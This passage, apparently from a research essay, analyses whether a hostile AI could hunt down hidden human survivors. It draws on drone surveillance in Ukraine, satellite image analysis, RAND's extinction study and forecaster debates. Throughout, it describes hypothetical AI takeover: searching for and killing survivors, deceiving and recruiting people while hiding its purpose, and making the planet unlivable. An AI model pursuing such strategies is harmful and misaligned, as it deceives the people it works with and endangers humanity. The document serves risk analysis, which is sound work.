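Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog post about how AI systems might overpower humanity, first considers AI that has no body but can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer, then AI that also operates robots, factories and military equipment. In a search for people, AI without a body would be better at analyzing what today's sensors and offices already record. AI with robots could also put sensors and machines where there are none now.

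| Limit on past searchers | A better analyst of today's sensors | An AI that controls many robots |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people to read pictures | Gone | Gone |
| Too few sensors, gaps between passes | Remains | Shrinks as fast as it can build |
| Sources never combined | Gone where records exist | Gone where records exist |
| No force on the ground | Remains, unless people act for it | Gone |
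| Borders, law, concern for bystanders | Depends on its goals and opponents | Depends on its goals and opponents |
| Dependence on informers | Smaller | Smaller still |
| Rock, soil and roofs | Remain | Remain, but machines can go inside |
| Resolution | Remains | Improves when machines move closer |
| False alarms | Fewer, down to a floor set by the pictures | Machines can go and check |
| Time and material to build machines | Hardly matters | The main limit |

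### Reading and combining what the sensors record

American photo interpreters in Vietnam had far more pictures than they could study. An AI would not have this problem. Cold Takes estimates, using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that whoever trains the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The forecast may be badly wrong, but even a thousandth as many copies would end the shortage of interpreters.

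Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, notes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (*Studies in Intelligence*, CIA, 2026) that anybody can commission commercial satellite pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. At that resolution, pictures of all the land on Earth would fill about 1.7 billion frames of a million pixels each. If 200,000 copies of an AI each looked at one frame a second, they would finish in under two and a half hours. They would find few people, though, because a person seen from above would be less than two pixels wide.

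Current models still read aerial pictures worse than people do. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on three sets of aerial pictures. On the drone pictures, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 52%, while people scored about 62%. On the other two sets, the best models scored 72% and 62%, more than 20 points behind people. The gap was smaller on the drone pictures because people did badly on them too. Stronger models have come out since, so the gaps have probably narrowed.

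*GeoScope* (2026) examined how a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, undercounts objects when a picture contains many. On drone pictures its error stayed within 15% for up to 40 objects. When the researchers cut the resolution to a third, the model undercounted however many objects there were, and by more than 20% once there were over 20. *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026), another set of tests on drone pictures, rates counts above 20 as hard for people as well. Dividing each picture into smaller views removed most of the shortfall in the detailed drone pictures, but only part of it in the degraded ones. The part that disappeared was due to a weakness in the model that a better one would fix. The rest probably came from detail that the pictures no longer contained.

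None of these tests involved people who were trying to hide, and the military results provide little evidence about such people. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, reports in *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* that software detects Russian hardware in drone video in 2.2 seconds. In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry gave companies access to five million battlefield images for training drone software, according to Texty.org.ua's *Українські оборонні компанії отримали 5 млн фото з поля бою* (2026). In Vasyl Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), a soldier says that AI picks out a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see at all.

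A year earlier, Ukrainian pilots had been less impressed by software that keeps a drone locked on a target. According to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, they thought it helped against air defence systems, other drones and antennas, which have regular outlines. One commander said it made pilots much less effective against most other targets. A man under a bush has no regular outline, but software may learn to recognise the traces around him instead, such as footpaths in snow.

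A better analyst would gain most from combining sources. Watling says the most transformative element of the war is constant observation of the battlefield, with the pictures merged and analysed across the whole force. According to Valentin Baryshnikov's *Враг на ладони* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers can follow the fighting in real time on a phone through a system called Delta. Mulligan expects AI to do something similar with civilian records. Cameras already store people's movements for long periods, and software can search backwards from a suspicious meeting to find where both people had been in the weeks before.

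In Abbottabad, a survey listed bin Laden's house as uninhabited although it had four gas and four electricity meters. A computer comparing the survey with the utility records would have found the contradiction at once. It would presumably also have found thousands of other houses with mistakes in their records, and somebody would have had to visit them. The couriers had bought the house with fake identity cards, and comparing false records can make them look more reliable than they are.

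### What better analysis cannot add

A far more capable AI could extract more information from an image, but it could not recover what the image doesn't contain, such as detail below the resolution limit or objects hidden by solid rock. When a faint signal does get through, as in a gravity survey over a tunnel, averaging repeated readings reduces the random error. But cutting that error to a fifth requires 25 readings in the same place, and these would take time on the ground however capable the AI was.

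False alarms have a floor for the same reason. For any object in a picture,

odds after looking = odds before × evidence

where the evidence is how many times likelier a person is than an animal to produce exactly this picture. Suppose an area contains one person and 2,000 large animals, and a blurred warm shape is 100 times likelier to come from a person. The odds that it is a person are then 100 to 2,000, or one to twenty. Past analysts, who were tired and hurried, did worse than this. A perfect analyst would reach one to twenty and could do no better with that picture alone. Getting further takes a sharper picture, another kind of sensor or a visit.

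Mulligan makes the same point with litter. Every day scores of people in any city drop paper cups, and very occasionally one of them is a spy leaving a message for a contact. He does not see how any surveillance system, with or without AI, could tell the spy's cup from the others. A security service can, however, pick up every cup that a known spy drops. He concludes that spies will depend more on not being suspected, and the same applies to fugitives who live among other people. But his argument depends on picking up cups taking a lot of work. A searcher with enough machines to collect every cup would mostly avoid the problem.

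### The drone-watched front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence about hiding from a searcher with plenty of sensors. In 2008 the United States had 76 Predators for all its wars. In 2026 Ukraine expects to make 10 million drones and Russia more than 7 million, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). These drones dominate a strip that soldiers call the kill zone. It is roughly 10 to 20 miles wide along a front of more than 700 miles, or about 18,000 to 36,000 square kilometres. If both countries used all their drones there, each square kilometre would get between 470 and 940 a year. Most are weapons that fly once, but their cameras also help crews find people.

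Drones caused under 10% of casualties in Ukraine in 2022 and around 80% in 2025, according to a French Institute of International Relations estimate quoted by Euromaidan Press (2026). The Kyiv Independent gives the same share for 2026. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, considers the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. He has an interest in that view, having since founded a company that supplies AI-enabled drones to the front. A more cautious RUSI commentary argues that terrain and concealment still matter but are "now contested differently", and that exposure brings punishment faster.

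Large, visible targets have become rare near the front in Ukraine. Watling reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023, but only 23 within 70 kilometres of the entire front in the first 24 days of August 2025.

Few people remain in the kill zone, and they hardly move. Rob Lee, an American analyst who lives in Ukraine, told NPR that in many places there are fewer than ten Ukrainian soldiers per mile, mostly underground in groups of two to four. Their main job is to report Russian movements to drone crews further back. A Ukrainian officer described a group that took four hours to walk one kilometre because the men hid whenever they heard a drone. People can therefore still move between drone passes, but at about a twentieth of normal walking speed. At that rate, crossing the whole kill zone would take about three to five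 days without rest. Darkness no longer helps, because the drones carry heat cameras, and the officer thought night was even more dangerous.

Weather still limits aerial surveillance. A senior Ukrainian officer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said that 30 to 40 Russians can slip into Pokrovsk when rain or fog hinders drones, but no more than ten in fair weather. Bare trees have also exposed positions on both sides.

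*The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) describes how much difference cover made to Maurin's volunteer platoon near Pokrovsk in January 2025. Eight of its men entered an open trench 80 metres long and were all out of action within 24 hours. The next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six riflemen in two holes under bushes held out for ten days against the same Russian assault, with a drone bringing them water and ammunition. But the Russians already knew where the trench was, so the comparison does not separate the effect of cover from that of surprise.

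Kostiantyn Vlasenko, a 49-year-old Ukrainian soldier, held out far longer. Radio Svoboda's *491 день на позиції, власноручна ампутація ніг* reports that he spent 491 days at the position. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian commanders report first known aerial drone rescue of wounded soldier* (2026), he and a comrade lived in a trench from May 2025 and received food by drone. Two soldiers died on the way to relieve them, and two more died trying to recover the bodies. When the trench flooded, the two men in it moved into a ruined school. A Russian drone spotted them as they went out to collect a parcel, and another killed the comrade and wounded Vlasenko, who eventually lost both feet. He then hid for months in an 80-by-60-centimetre pit under the school's boiler. Russian drones destroyed two ground robots that his commanders sent for him, and in early October 2026 a heavy drone lifted him out.

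Five people died and one survived, and nobody knows how many similar positions had no survivors. *Ukrainos kario išpažintis*, from the Lithuanian outlet 15min, describes a second known case, a conscript who spent 346 days in a small isolated trench. Both men became known because they lived, which is another example of the selection effect.

The soldiers had help that a fugitive from an AI might lack. Their own side fed them from the air, jammed and shot down many of the drones looking for them, and bombarded Russian drone crews during Vlasenko's rescue. Watling notes that interception and bad weather together open local gaps in coverage. But the soldiers were also easier to find than a fugitive would be, because they had to stay near a front line the enemy was already watching.

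Finding people has also become easier than killing them. Watling saw that Ukrainian drone operators "can see far more targets than they can hit". Small drones carry too little explosive to break into a well-dug position, so armies use artillery or larger bombs. An ordinary building offers less protection. In The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a drone pilot named Meskov said that a drone followed him and other soldiers into a building and exploded near his leg, shattering his knee. Bin Laden's roof, too, hid him only from sensors that stayed outside.

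### Building and running the machines

The kill zone in Ukraine covers between about one eight-thousandth and one four-thousandth of the world's land. To watch all of that land as densely, a searcher would need 70 billion to 140 billion drones a year. This is an overestimate, because the two armies use up drones fighting each other and much of the world's land is empty desert or ice, but it gives a sense of how much more it would take to watch the whole planet.

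Drone production can grow quickly. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million in 2025, a 900-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, another 12 or 13 doublings would reach the larger numbers in about four years. But Ukraine began from almost nothing and could buy motors, batteries and chips from a world economy that already made them. A searcher trying to multiply the output of the whole world would also have to multiply the mines, factories and power stations behind it, and there is no comparable record of how fast that can be done.

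People run those mines, factories and power stations now. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also kill itself. The grid would fail, the specialised chips it runs on would wear out after five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in the heads of engineers at a few companies. An AI could learn these skills, but it would have to practise to be sure it had them, and people could notice it running a chip factory more easily than they could notice hostile plans. One reader fairly objected that the post makes no serious attempt to imagine how a capable AI would get around these obstacles. The argument shows that the AI would need some time, but not how much.

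*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, guesses that an AI already in control of a country would need about a year to build this infrastructure, but gives no calculation. It names chip factories as the main difficulty and notes that the robots and factories would be visible, and open to attack, before they were finished. Someone hiding at that stage would face a searcher that still had other enemies and still needed people's work.

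### Borders, law and bystanders

Greater capability would not remove the concern for bystanders and the respect for borders that protected some earlier hiders, but a misaligned AI might have neither to begin with. (It might also not need to find each person, which is a separate matter from whether it could.)

But a government respects another country's airspace partly because that country may shoot down its aircraft or retaliate. A hostile AI would face the same danger as long as someone could still defend the airspace. Cold Takes considers whether many AI systems in different hands would balance one another, and argues that this would not help if the systems shared goals that differ from ours and worked together. If they did not cooperate, a fugitive could still be safer on one side of a border than on the other. In Ukraine, for example, each army keeps the other from watching all of its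 territory.

A far more capable AI would also have to choose where to use its resources. It has no voters to object to the expense of a long hunt, but every drone looking for one family in a forest is unavailable for other work. To keep searching, it would have to place a high value on finding the last few fugitives. Whether it would depends on its goals, which the history of manhunts does not help predict.

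### Whether the searcher would still need informers

Mulligan, who speaks for himself and not for the CIA, makes the best-developed case that human sources will become more valuable as AI spreads. He argues that as AI makes good pictures and intercepts cheap, every country will have them, so an advantage over rivals will have to come from somewhere else. He compares this with betting on horses. Gamblers with statistical models made fortunes when few others had them. Once everyone had them, the advantage again came partly from people who could judge a horse by eye.

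He also expects AI to make forgeries very common. If a country hid its real telephone calls among ten times as many fake ones, intercepting them would be useless unless an agent inside could say which were real. Some information, such as a leader's intentions, never enters a computer that an outsider could reach. One of his examples is an "off-switch" for an AI, which its makers would keep secret from it.

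Much of this does not apply to a hostile AI hunting people. Mulligan says most of his argument assumes AI does not exterminate or subjugate humanity. The betting comparison is about gaining an advantage over rivals with the same tools, and he accepts that machines may collect better intelligence overall than people do. A family in a cave has no satellites, so a searcher does not need that kind of advantage, only a good enough chance of finding them. The forgeries would matter if somebody was still producing them for the hiders, but people who have given up telephones have no calls to disguise.

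Mulligan's last argument favors the hiders more than the searcher. He writes that if an AI escaped human control, it would compromise phones and email, but spies could still pass messages by hand using their old methods. Neither Abu Musab al-Zarqawi's adviser nor bin Laden's courier gave away his leader's home by telephone, but both led the Americans there by travelling. Mulligan also expects cheap drones to follow suspected spies around the clock and watch every exit of a building they enter. The searcher might therefore need fewer people to follow a courier, but it would still need to learn whom to follow.

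That was the informers' most important contribution, and part of it cannot come from anywhere else. In 1998 George Nordmann knew that Eric Rudolph had come to ask him for food. If no camera recorded the visit, searchers could learn of it only from one of the two men. A searcher that doesn't get such knowledge from people will miss some fugitives, however capable its computers are.

Whether people would tell an AI where others are hiding is less clear. The farmer who reported Che Guevara's band expected to go on living under the Bolivian government. People who believed an AI meant to kill everyone would gain nothing by helping it, and some people helping fugitives have kept silent even when offered millions. But an AI need not reveal what it is or what it wants, and people may talk if they think they are helping the police or saving a relative. Cold Takes predicts that AI systems will recruit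 people through deception, threats and promises, and Mulligan cites research in which models already rival people at persuasion in limited settings.

The kill zone suggests that a searcher depends less on informers where sensors are dense. In Meduza's account, a drone was overhead when Vlasenko and his comrade came out to collect a parcel, and no informer had given them away.

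## Whether hidden survivors make human extinction by AI unlikely

A manhunt only has to find one person, but an AI trying to kill everyone would have to eliminate every group of survivors on Earth, so it might not finish even if it almost never failed against any one group. Several researchers and forecasters have given this as a reason to think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction. Most replies concern ways an AI could kill people without finding them.

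### The RAND study

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and two colleagues. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

Nuclear weapons fitted the hypothesis best. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive. Humans live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

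The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI's main difficulty would then be communities that isolated themselves when the pandemic began. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report, the AI would have to take further action to reach and exterminate them. The team did not rule out this route to extinction, but could not determine whether it was likely.

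An AI that still depended on human workers would struggle to take such follow-up action. Like AI Impacts, the RAND team expected that the infrastructure AI relies on would shut down once enough people had died.

The team also considered combinations of weapons. Two unrelated pathogens that each killed 99.99% of people would together leave about 80 survivors, if escaping one didn't make a person more likely to escape the other. In practice, an island that one pathogen never reached would probably escape the other too. The report's example avoids this problem by pairing a pathogen with nuclear strikes, which the AI aims at the population centres that remain after the disease.

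The case that came closest to refuting the hypothesis was extreme warming from industrial gases, which could kill survivors without anyone hunting them. Some of these gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat but was unsure what part an AI would play in it.

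Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need the goal of causing it, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without people. He thought someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The study therefore supports the dispersal argument less than its starting hypothesis suggests.

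### The forecasters' argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people debated and estimated the chances of various disasters. Eighty were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting political and economic events, and the rest were experts. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on AISafety.info, quotes a participant who wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI was that killing nearly everyone is "incredibly difficult". Participants pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes.

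The tournament counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction, so an AI would have had to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to cause it. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI doing this by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. Both figures also reflect doubts about whether AI would become powerful enough or turn hostile, so they are poor evidence about whether dispersal would protect people. The forecasters finished in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

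A smaller exercise in 2023, with 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it, separated these doubts better. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The sceptics nevertheless put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, against 20% for the concerned group, and eight weeks of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the main sources of disagreement was whether killing all humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI.

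Some recent estimates from inside the industry are high. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that such estimates are wild guesses. It's hard to tell how much weight people gave to survivors in remote places when making these estimates.

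### Where insurgents and fugitives come in

None of these people seem to have based the argument on insurgents or fugitives. Vermeer's article mentions neither, and the forecasters cited desert populations and isolated tribes. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones "mop up" survivors such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes the passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He doubts that the weapons would work so well, partly because he expects the defenders to have powerful AI too. If he is right, the drones would have many more survivors to find.

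*Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, also describes an exercise published by RAND with a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", but the insurgents in the name are machines.

A short story in Small Wars Journal (2025) applies guerrilla methods to resisting an AI that rules people. A character called Wraith teaches a group how to organise against the AI, Sky-GAN. He replaces the traditional underground with burner accounts and hidden communication channels, and spies and informants with sympathisers who secretly alter the system's data. The story is about resisting a government, which still needs its subjects, so it has little bearing on whether anyone could survive an attempt to kill everybody.

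The claim that people could outlast a hostile AI, based on the record of guerrillas and fugitives, is therefore largely a reconstruction of how military history might support the dispersal argument. How much that history supports the argument depends on how closely survivors of an AI attack would resemble people who hid in the past.

### How survivors would differ from past hiders

Osama bin Laden and, allegedly, Dezi Freeman hid in houses because other people could shop, drive and answer the door for them. Those helpers were safe as long as nobody connected them with the fugitive. An AI trying to kill everyone would look for the helpers too.

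An AI that wanted every person dead would only have to distinguish people from animals and warm rocks, without recognising anyone. Bin Laden was so hard to find among Pakistan's 180 million people because searchers had to recognise him. Once most of the population had died, there would also be fewer harmless explanations for a light or a footprint. American troops gained a similar advantage on a small scale near Cu Chi when they moved the villagers out.

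Unlike some past searchers, an AI might also never tire of the search, but rock, soil and thick forest would still block its sensors.

The biggest difference is that survivors of an extinction attempt would have to keep a society going. They would have to feed and warm themselves, and raise children who could do the same. People who hid in the past did so alone, in families or in bands, and got their food, clothes and recruits from the outside world.

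Food is the hardest thing to hide. A hectare of upland rice feeds five people, so a group of 25 needs five hectares of fields, all open to the sky. The radar satellite NISAR can distinguish 400 spots in each hectare. For some years, abandoned farmland would cause many false alarms. But harvested land changes with the seasons differently from land going wild, and software could look for the difference.

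Stored food postpones this problem. Five people need a tonne of grain a year, so the group would need 150 tonnes to stay under cover for 30 years, and their children would then have to come out and farm. A submarine crew would run out much sooner, because submarines usually carry food for only about three months.

Hunting and gathering leaves fewer marks on the land but requires much more land. At one person per ten square kilometres, within the usual range for hunter-gatherers, 3,000 people would occupy 30,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Belgium. They would have to move around that area, and in a cold climate they would need fires all winter.

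Desert herders and isolated tribes, the groups the forecasters named, best meet these needs because they already live in lasting populations, though the herders also trade with towns. But they are not hidden, and Brazilian officials have photographed some of the isolated villages from the air. The men who hid well in the military cases mostly lived on what other people produced.

Children are the remaining need. In a closed group where 25 people have children in each generation, the average degree of inbreeding after t generations is about

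inbreeding = 1 − (1 − 1 ÷ (2 × 25))^t

After ten generations, or about 250 years, the small group's inbreeding coefficient is 18%, compared with 12.5% for the child of two half-siblings and 25% for the child of a brother and sister. With 3,000 parents in each generation, the group's coefficient after ten generations would be only about 0.2%. Small groups are also vulnerable to bad luck. If only six children grow up in a generation, there is a 3% chance that all are the same sex.

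Some small groups overcome all this. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled on the remote Pacific island of Pitcairn with a group of Polynesians, some of whom they had kidnapped. There were fewer than 30 settlers in all. A naval ship sent to arrest the mutineers caught others on Tahiti but did not find Pitcairn, and no outsider is known to have met the settlers until 1808. By 1856 about 190 people lived there. This is a better precedent for hidden survivors than any guerrilla band, since the settlers fed themselves and raised families while the navy looked for them. But they farmed in the open, and one aerial photograph would have shown their fields.

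### The arithmetic of many groups

Suppose 1,000 separate groups are hiding and the AI eventually finds each of them with 99% probability. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it finds them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and on average ten groups escape. For an even chance of finding everyone, the AI would have to find each group with a probability of about 99.93%. This is the strongest form of the dispersal argument, because an AI could search better than anyone in history and still leave people alive.

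This result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has a method that kills everybody, such as ruining the atmosphere, and a 90% chance that it has to hunt the groups one by one, with a 98.9% chance of finding each. Any particular group still has a 99% chance of dying, but the chance that all of them die is now about 10%, more than 2,000 times as high as before.

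Whatever hid a person from one pass of a sensor will probably hide him from the next, so dependence between passes helps him. But dependence between many groups hiding from the same searcher hurts them, because whatever exposes one group may expose the rest. If they all rely on caves, for example, a machine that is good at searching caves would endanger them all.

Groups are also less likely to survive the longer they have to hide. If a group has a 20% chance of discovery each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The table applies that risk to 1,000 independent groups.

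| Years of searching | Chance that a given group is still hidden | Average number of groups left | Chance that any group is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 107 | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 12 | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 1.2 | 71% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 0.01 | 1.4% |

At a yearly risk of 20%, a group's cumulative risk reaches the 99% of the first calculation after 21 years. The dispersal argument therefore looks strong for the first two decades but fails over the next three because the search continues. The number of surviving groups would probably fall more slowly than this, since the AI would find the careless groups early and the rest would be harder to find. If the yearly risk were 5%, about six of the 1,000 groups would remain after a century.

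Groups might also grow and split. Human populations rarely grow by more than about 3% a year for long, roughly the rate at which Pitcairn's grew in the first half of the nineteenth century. New groups therefore could not replace the lost ones if the AI found 20% of groups each year, but they could if it found only 1% or 2%, and the survivors might then last indefinitely. So survivors could withstand some yearly risk of being found, but it would have to be far lower than the risk most famous fugitives ran.

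These calculations count groups, but a population needs a minimum number of people to last. If each group had 25 people, 1,000 groups would contain 25,000 people, and ten surviving groups only 250. Keeping 3,000 people alive would take 120 groups, and fewer than that would remain after ten years at a yearly risk of 20%. The remaining groups could try to join up, but people who travel to find one another are easier to detect.

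Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the loss of a population's ability to reproduce from extinction, which happens only when the last person dies. An AI could therefore make extinction almost inevitable decades before it happened, and might not need to find the last few groups. They also support part of the dispersal argument, insisting that a war or a collapse does not amount to extinction and that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

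### Extinction without a search

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, objected that the RAND team had measured the wrong thing. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. The Observatory reckoned that an attacker therefore had to kill only about 0.01% of the population to take control. An AI that had taken control of the world this way could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

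The Dutch surrendered because they expected to go on living under occupation. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them would have less reason to give up, so the 0.01% may not carry over unless the AI concealed its intentions. The point about time is stronger. Under the yearly-risk formula, a group that cannot multiply will eventually be found if its risk stays constant and above zero. An AI in control would have no deadline and no rival power stations or armies to worry about, so it could take as long as it needed to build search machines.

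AISafety.info's article goes further and argues that the AI might not need to search for survivors. A misaligned AI with uncontested control could keep doubling its industry. It might cover the land with power stations and factories, capture the sun's energy, warm the surface with waste heat, or cool it to help its computers run. Survivors would die because the planet could no longer support them.

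A rough calculation shows how quickly waste heat could do this. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. That is 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with about 240 watts that the planet absorbs from the sun. Suppose an AI started at today's human energy use, doubled it every year, and relied on a source such as nuclear fusion, which adds heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. After 13 years its waste heat would exceed the heat absorbed from the sun. To shed twice as much heat as now, the Earth would have to become roughly 50 degrees Celsius warmer, and most people would die long before that. If energy use grew by 2% a year instead, it would take more than four centuries to reach the same level.

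Hiding gives almost no protection against a change of this kind. Ten metres of rock hides people from aircraft, but it delays heat from the surface by only a few years. The 0.004% calculation also fails here, because the change would reach every group at once.

However, the calculation assumes that industry keeps doubling. An AI might put its industry in space, where sunlight is constant and heat does not build up on a planet, or it might want to keep the Earth cool. AISafety.info's article also lists conditions under which people could survive, such as the AI being stopped partway through its takeover or caring about people at least a little. Much of the argument depends on the AI caring about nothing that resembles human life, and the history of hiding does not show whether that is likely.

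Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, take a similar view. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they write that the most likely outcome of rushing to build such systems is an AI that consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a slower version in which no person or machine sets out to kill humanity. After debates in the late 2020s, more and more countries grant some robots legal rights, and from 2030 robots take over almost all the remaining paid work. Owners then earn more from solar panels and other equipment for machines than from farms. Food supplies dwindle, and pollution that doesn't affect machines rises. Some people protest violently,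 and the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years after the farming industry ends, most of the remaining people have died of starvation or other side effects.

Critch and Tsimerman define such an event as one that kills all or almost all humans, so a few survivors would not contradict their scenario. People who live by hunting or on land too poor for solar panels might last the longest, since they never bought food from the farms. The scenario therefore gives good support for a collapse in human numbers but weaker support for complete extinction. Survivors would still have less and less room as machines covered the world.

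Vermeer wrote that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems to contradict Critch and Tsimerman. They differ mainly because they chose different scenarios. The RAND team considered three weapons that someone would have to use on purpose, but did not consider an economy that no longer had any use for people. An AI in such an economy could cause extinction without having it as a goal, though Vermeer lists that goal as the first of his four requirements.

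### Whether an AI would leave survivors alone

Some of the tournament's forecasters thought an AI would have no reason to bother with remote people, in which case some survivors would not have to hide well. One team wrote that an AI would not try to exterminate the world's raccoons, because they are no threat to it, and that the same was true of tribes in places like Papua New Guinea. Another doubted that even an AI bent on using up the world's resources would search every small island and jungle village for people.

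AISafety.info's article partly agrees, accepting that an AI might not go out of its way to kill such people, at least until they began to rebuild civilisation. Their safety would then depend on staying few and poor. A population of 3,000 that grew by 3% a year would reach a million in about two centuries, and at some point the AI would have to decide whether to keep leaving them alone.

The concerned group in the 2023 exercise instead pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. Climate change probably contributed to many of those losses, but the hunters are unlikely to have planned them, and the animals had whole continents to disperse across. The animals that have done best alongside people, such as rats and raccoons, are small, breed quickly and can live on scraps.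 Humans are large, breed slowly and need a lot of land to feed themselves, so they may be more like the lost mammals than like raccoons.
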